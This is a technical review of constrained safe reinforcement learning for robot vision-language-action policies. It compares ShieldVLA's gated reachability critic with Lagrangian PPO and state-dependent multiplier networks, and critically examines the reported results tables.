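ShieldVLA, published in September 2026, relies on the distinction between being safe now and being able to stay safe. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines the safe set as the situations that currently violate no constraint, and a policy's feasible set as those from which that policy will never violate one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the car hasn't hit anything yet but no policy can prevent the crash.

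ShieldVLA trains a critic Q to make this judgment. The critic works with a safety margin ℓ, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative during a violation. Its training target is

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min(ℓ(s), Q in the next situation)

An ordinary cost critic adds up future costs, whereas this one estimates how bad the worst moment ahead will be. If the margin is 0.5 now, Q in the next situation is −0.2 and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.005 − 0.198 = −0.193. The critic learns to treat the current situation as dangerous before any violation occurs. In the three environments with continuous actions, the next Q value uses the action the current policy would take, so the critic estimates whether this policy will stay safe rather than whether any policy could.

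To compute the margins, a vision-language model with eight billion parameters scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre. A logistic regression then converts the weighted total of these scores into a margin. The regression is fitted to a single label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

During policy training, the critic acts as a gate. If Q is above a small threshold δ, the policy receives only the usual PPO update for reward. Otherwise it receives only an update towards actions with a higher Q, multiplied by a weight β. After each round, the program changes β by dual ascent:

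β ← β + η(C − d), kept between 0.5 and 15

ShieldVLA therefore still has a single learned multiplier driven by average cost, but β acts only in situations the critic rates as dangerous. It can still affect behaviour elsewhere because the policy uses the same network parameters in every situation.

*Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had already proposed a similar split, but it also required that reward updates inside the feasible region not let the robot leave it. ShieldVLA drops this condition and has only the threshold as a buffer. In a test on a simple simulated car, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the average cost from 4.24 to 0.82. Developers choose δ by hand, so the gate adds a sensitive setting of its own.

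### ShieldVLA against SafeVLA in five environments

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with their own runs of SafeVLA's Lagrangian PPO. In Dubins-VL, a small custom network drives the simple car. In TurtleBot-Nav, the navigation VLA OmniVLA drives a wheeled robot to a coloured ball. The two Safety-CHORES tasks use SafeVLA's small household policy. In Franka-Reach, OpenVLA-OFT moves a robot arm past a cylinder. The table gives safe success rates and average costs over 200 test episodes.

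| Environment | SafeVLA rerun | ShieldVLA | Reduction in cost | ShieldVLA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 22% / 2.66 | 32% / 1.30 | 51% | 3.0 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 34% / 14.6 | 54% / 6.90 | 53% | 3.0 |
| Safety-CHORES, finding | 59% / 1.82 | 68% / 1.44 | 21% | 2.32 |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching | 34% / 8.98 | 49% / 5.50 | 39% | 8.67 |
| Franka-Reach | 34% / 13.4 | 45% / 3.50 | 74% | 2.0 |

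ShieldVLA did better on both measures everywhere. The paper gives the average reduction in cost as 57%, but that number doesn't match its table. The mean of the five reductions is about 47%, and comparing the summed costs gives 55%. The claimed average gain of 13 percentage points in safe success is correct.

The Safety-CHORES reruns also provide safe success rates, which SafeVLA's own results lack. The reruns' average costs are close to the published ones. If their success rates also matched the published 86.5% for finding and 63.7% for fetching, roughly a third of the successful searches and almost half of the successful fetches included a violation.

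ShieldVLA exceeded its cost budget in two environments, by 130% on TurtleBot-Nav and 75% on Franka-Reach. The TurtleBot test episodes could last four times as long as the training episodes, which may explain the overrun there. The unit of cost on Franka-Reach is unclear. According to the paper, an episode ends when the arm touches the cylinder, so an average cost of 13.4 can't be a count of steps in contact.

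If the SafeVLA reruns had the same budgets, they went almost five times over budget on TurtleBot-Nav and almost seven times over on Franka-Reach. That would mean λ failed to enforce even the average constraint, perhaps because of unsuitable settings or too little training, and we could learn little from these two comparisons about how a single multiplier performs when it works. SafeVLA met the budget on Dubins-VL and finding objects, so the constraint did not push its cost any lower there.

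Tayal and Nambi trained ShieldVLA with three random seeds but report only one SafeVLA result per environment. They describe the variation between seeds as small compared with ShieldVLA's lead. That is true of most of the table, but for finding objects, the lead in cost is 0.38 and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.23. All five environments are simulations.

ShieldVLA's costs also held up better when the colours and lighting changed. On the finding task, new colours raised SafeVLA's cost from 1.82 to 3.42, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 1.17. The paper states that the trained policy runs without the gate, so the policy must have learned something during training that carries over better to the changed scenes. This rules out the paper's own explanation, that the critic becomes more pessimistic in unfamiliar scenes and the gate therefore steers the robot towards recovery sooner.

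### Where the improvement comes from

ShieldVLA changes the critic, the safety labels and the policy update at once. To separate their effects, Tayal and Nambi tested two more versions on TurtleBot-Nav. One keeps the new critic and labels but replaces the gate with a Lagrangian penalty. The other keeps the gate but replaces the vision-language model's scores with a simple collision signal. On this task, each unit of cost is a tenth of a second spent too close to the obstacle.

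| Training | Safe success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| New critic and labels, penalty | 33% | 7.80 |
| New critic and labels, gate (ShieldVLA) | 54% | 6.90 |
| New critic with collision signal, gate | 31% | 2.80 |

Cost fell by 7.7 units in total. Replacing SafeVLA's critic and labels while keeping a single multiplier accounts for 6.8 of those units, or 88%. The gate accounts for the remaining 0.9, about twice the standard deviation across ShieldVLA's seeds. The gate mainly affected safe success, which rose by 21 points. The number of test episodes gives a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance in the choice of episodes is unlikely to explain this rise, though the paper reports only one result for the penalty version.

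This comparison might seem to confirm that a penalty in harmless situations makes the robot timid. The formula for the penalty version rules that out as a direct cause. It adds

λ · max(0, −Q)

to the loss, which is zero wherever the critic considers the robot safe. Neither version penalizes those situations, apart from a possible difference near the threshold. The versions differ mainly in dangerous situations, where the penalty version still trains on reward and the gated version doesn't.

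The layout of the task may explain why that matters so much. Each episode places the obstacle on the straight line between the robot and its goal, and the robot earns reward by getting closer to the goal. Near the obstacle, the reward therefore pulls the robot towards a violation, and the gate removes this pull. A larger λ might have the same effect. The gate would probably help less in a task where the reward doesn't lead the robot through the obstacle.

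The gate can also be too restrictive. Tayal and Nambi suggest that it switches off the reward too early when it uses the collision signal, which gives the critic no gradual warning of danger. On Franka-Reach, the collision-signal version had a cost of only 1.20, but its safe success rate was 25%, lower than SafeVLA's. Yet it met the listed budget in all four environments where they tested it, which the full method did not. On the fetching task, it also had a higher safe success rate than the full method, 60% against 49%. Someone whose main requirement is to stay within the budget might prefer it.

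### Giving each situation its own multiplier

The other approach keeps the Lagrangian but replaces λ with a network λ(s). Ma and colleagues introduced this to enforce a separate limit for every starting situation:

expected cost from s ≤ d, for every starting situation s where some policy can achieve it

Ma and colleagues prove that, when every starting situation is feasible, a policy that meets this constraint also meets the average budget. The stricter constraint therefore can't raise the best achievable reward. According to another theorem in the same paper, the reward is at least as high as under the average budget, so both results can hold only if the two rewards are equal. The second theorem assumes, among other things, that the starting situations form a convex set, which a kitchen and a workshop do not.

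After ideal training, λ(s) would be zero where the constraint has no effect and positive where the robot is exactly at the limit. Where no policy can meet the limit, λ(s) would grow forever, so *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) caps it. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) adds a network that outputs λ(s) to PPO for driving and treats any situation where λ(s) exceeds a threshold as infeasible. The network therefore also shows which situations are dangerous, which a single λ can't do.

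Ma and colleagues tested the method on two Safety Gym tasks. They called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. The table compares their method with Lagrangian PPO over 100 test episodes.

| Task | Method | Reward | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Multiplier network | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | Lagrangian PPO | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
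| Car-Goal | Multiplier network | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | Lagrangian PPO | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |

On Car-Goal, Lagrangian PPO meets the 10% limit on average, but almost half its episodes exceed it. The multiplier network nearly eliminates such episodes but earns less reward. Its average is also much lower, so some of the improvement may come from being more cautious overall. Training Lagrangian PPO with a 6% limit would show how much. The multiplier network's underlying algorithm also differs from PPO in that it learns from stored past experience.

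### Why multiplier networks are hard to train

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still oscillates. Each λ(s) lags behind the policy just as a single λ does, and using a network adds new problems. For example, an update for one situation also changes the multiplier in others. Suppose, for simplicity, that λ(s) is one weight w times a feature of the situation, and that the feature is 2 beside a stove and 1 in the hallway next to it. The policy exceeds its limit beside the stove, so λ should rise by 0.1 there and stay the same in the hallway. Plain gradient ascent adds 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to w, which raises λ by 0.4 beside the stove and by 0.2 in the hallway. The robot then becomes too cautious in the hallway, which is the problem separate multipliers were meant to solve.

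Forgetting is another problem. Once the robot learns to avoid the stove, it collects less data there, and updates on data from elsewhere can erase the penalty even though the stove is still dangerous.

In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues combine two remedies. They add the same quadratic penalty as the ordinary augmented Lagrangian. They also calculate a target for the multiplier in each sampled situation,

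target = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

and train the network to match these targets by regression. F(s) is the predicted future cost from s, and ρ is the strength of the quadratic penalty. If λ(s) is 0.4, F(s) is 0.05 and ρ is 2, the target is 0.5. In the hallway, where F(s) is zero, the target equals the current multiplier, so the regression resists the unwanted rise.

In theory the constraint is F(s) ≤ 0, which allows no violations. Since cost is never negative, the target could then never fall below the current multiplier, and any excess penalty would remain. The experiments instead allow a discounted cost of 0.1 to prevent excessive caution, according to the paper. With a discount factor of 0.99, this permits a 10% chance of one immediate violation, or a certain violation 230 steps later.

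The paper proves that the multipliers converge, but it assumes that reward is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent the required functions exactly. The zero-gap theorem for an average budget does not need the convexity assumption. The usual way to avoid that assumption is to describe a policy by how often it visits each situation, but Zhang and colleagues explain that this approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many constraints.

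The tests covered eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 units. The method had the best overall balance of reward and cost and oscillated less than the earlier multiplier network. Replacing the regression with gradient ascent made training less stable again. In maps of the learned multiplier, the area of high λ around an obstacle grew as the robot moved faster, which makes physical sense because a faster robot needs more distance to brake.

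Comparing a single λ with the earlier network is the fairest test of whether separate multipliers help, since both used plain dual ascent and the same underlying algorithm. Both oscillated strongly. On the harder tasks, in which robots press buttons among hazards, the single λ led to severe violations and the network to excessive caution. Separate multipliers alone did not solve the problem, and the paper doesn't test a single λ with all of the new method's stabilizing changes.

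Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, go further by letting the multiplier depend on the action as well as the situation. Their constraint requires each step to preserve almost all of the robot's estimated chance of staying safe. On four simulated tasks with four training seeds, this balanced reward and safety better than two other constrained methods. They also tested a robot arm that pours almonds into a pan, but without a multiplier. In that test, they used the safety estimate to choose among actions proposed by a fixed policy.

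### What this would require for a large VLA

No published study appears to have trained a billion-parameter VLA with a safety multiplier that depends on the situation. The multiplier network in *BEE* enforces agreement with human corrections, not a safety budget.

A safety version would depend heavily on its critic. A program can measure the average cost directly from completed episodes, so a single λ responds to real violations even if the critic is wrong. A household robot is rarely in exactly the same situation twice, so the critic has to estimate the cost from each situation. If it predicts a low cost when a glass is near the edge of a table, λ(s) will stay low there even if the robot keeps breaking glasses.

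Separate budgets for a few groups of situations would be a simpler compromise. In the example with two rooms, the developer needs only two multipliers and can measure the average cost in each room directly. The same approach could cover homes with small children or tasks with knives. It would not protect against a rare hazard within a group, and each group would need enough episodes for a reliable average.
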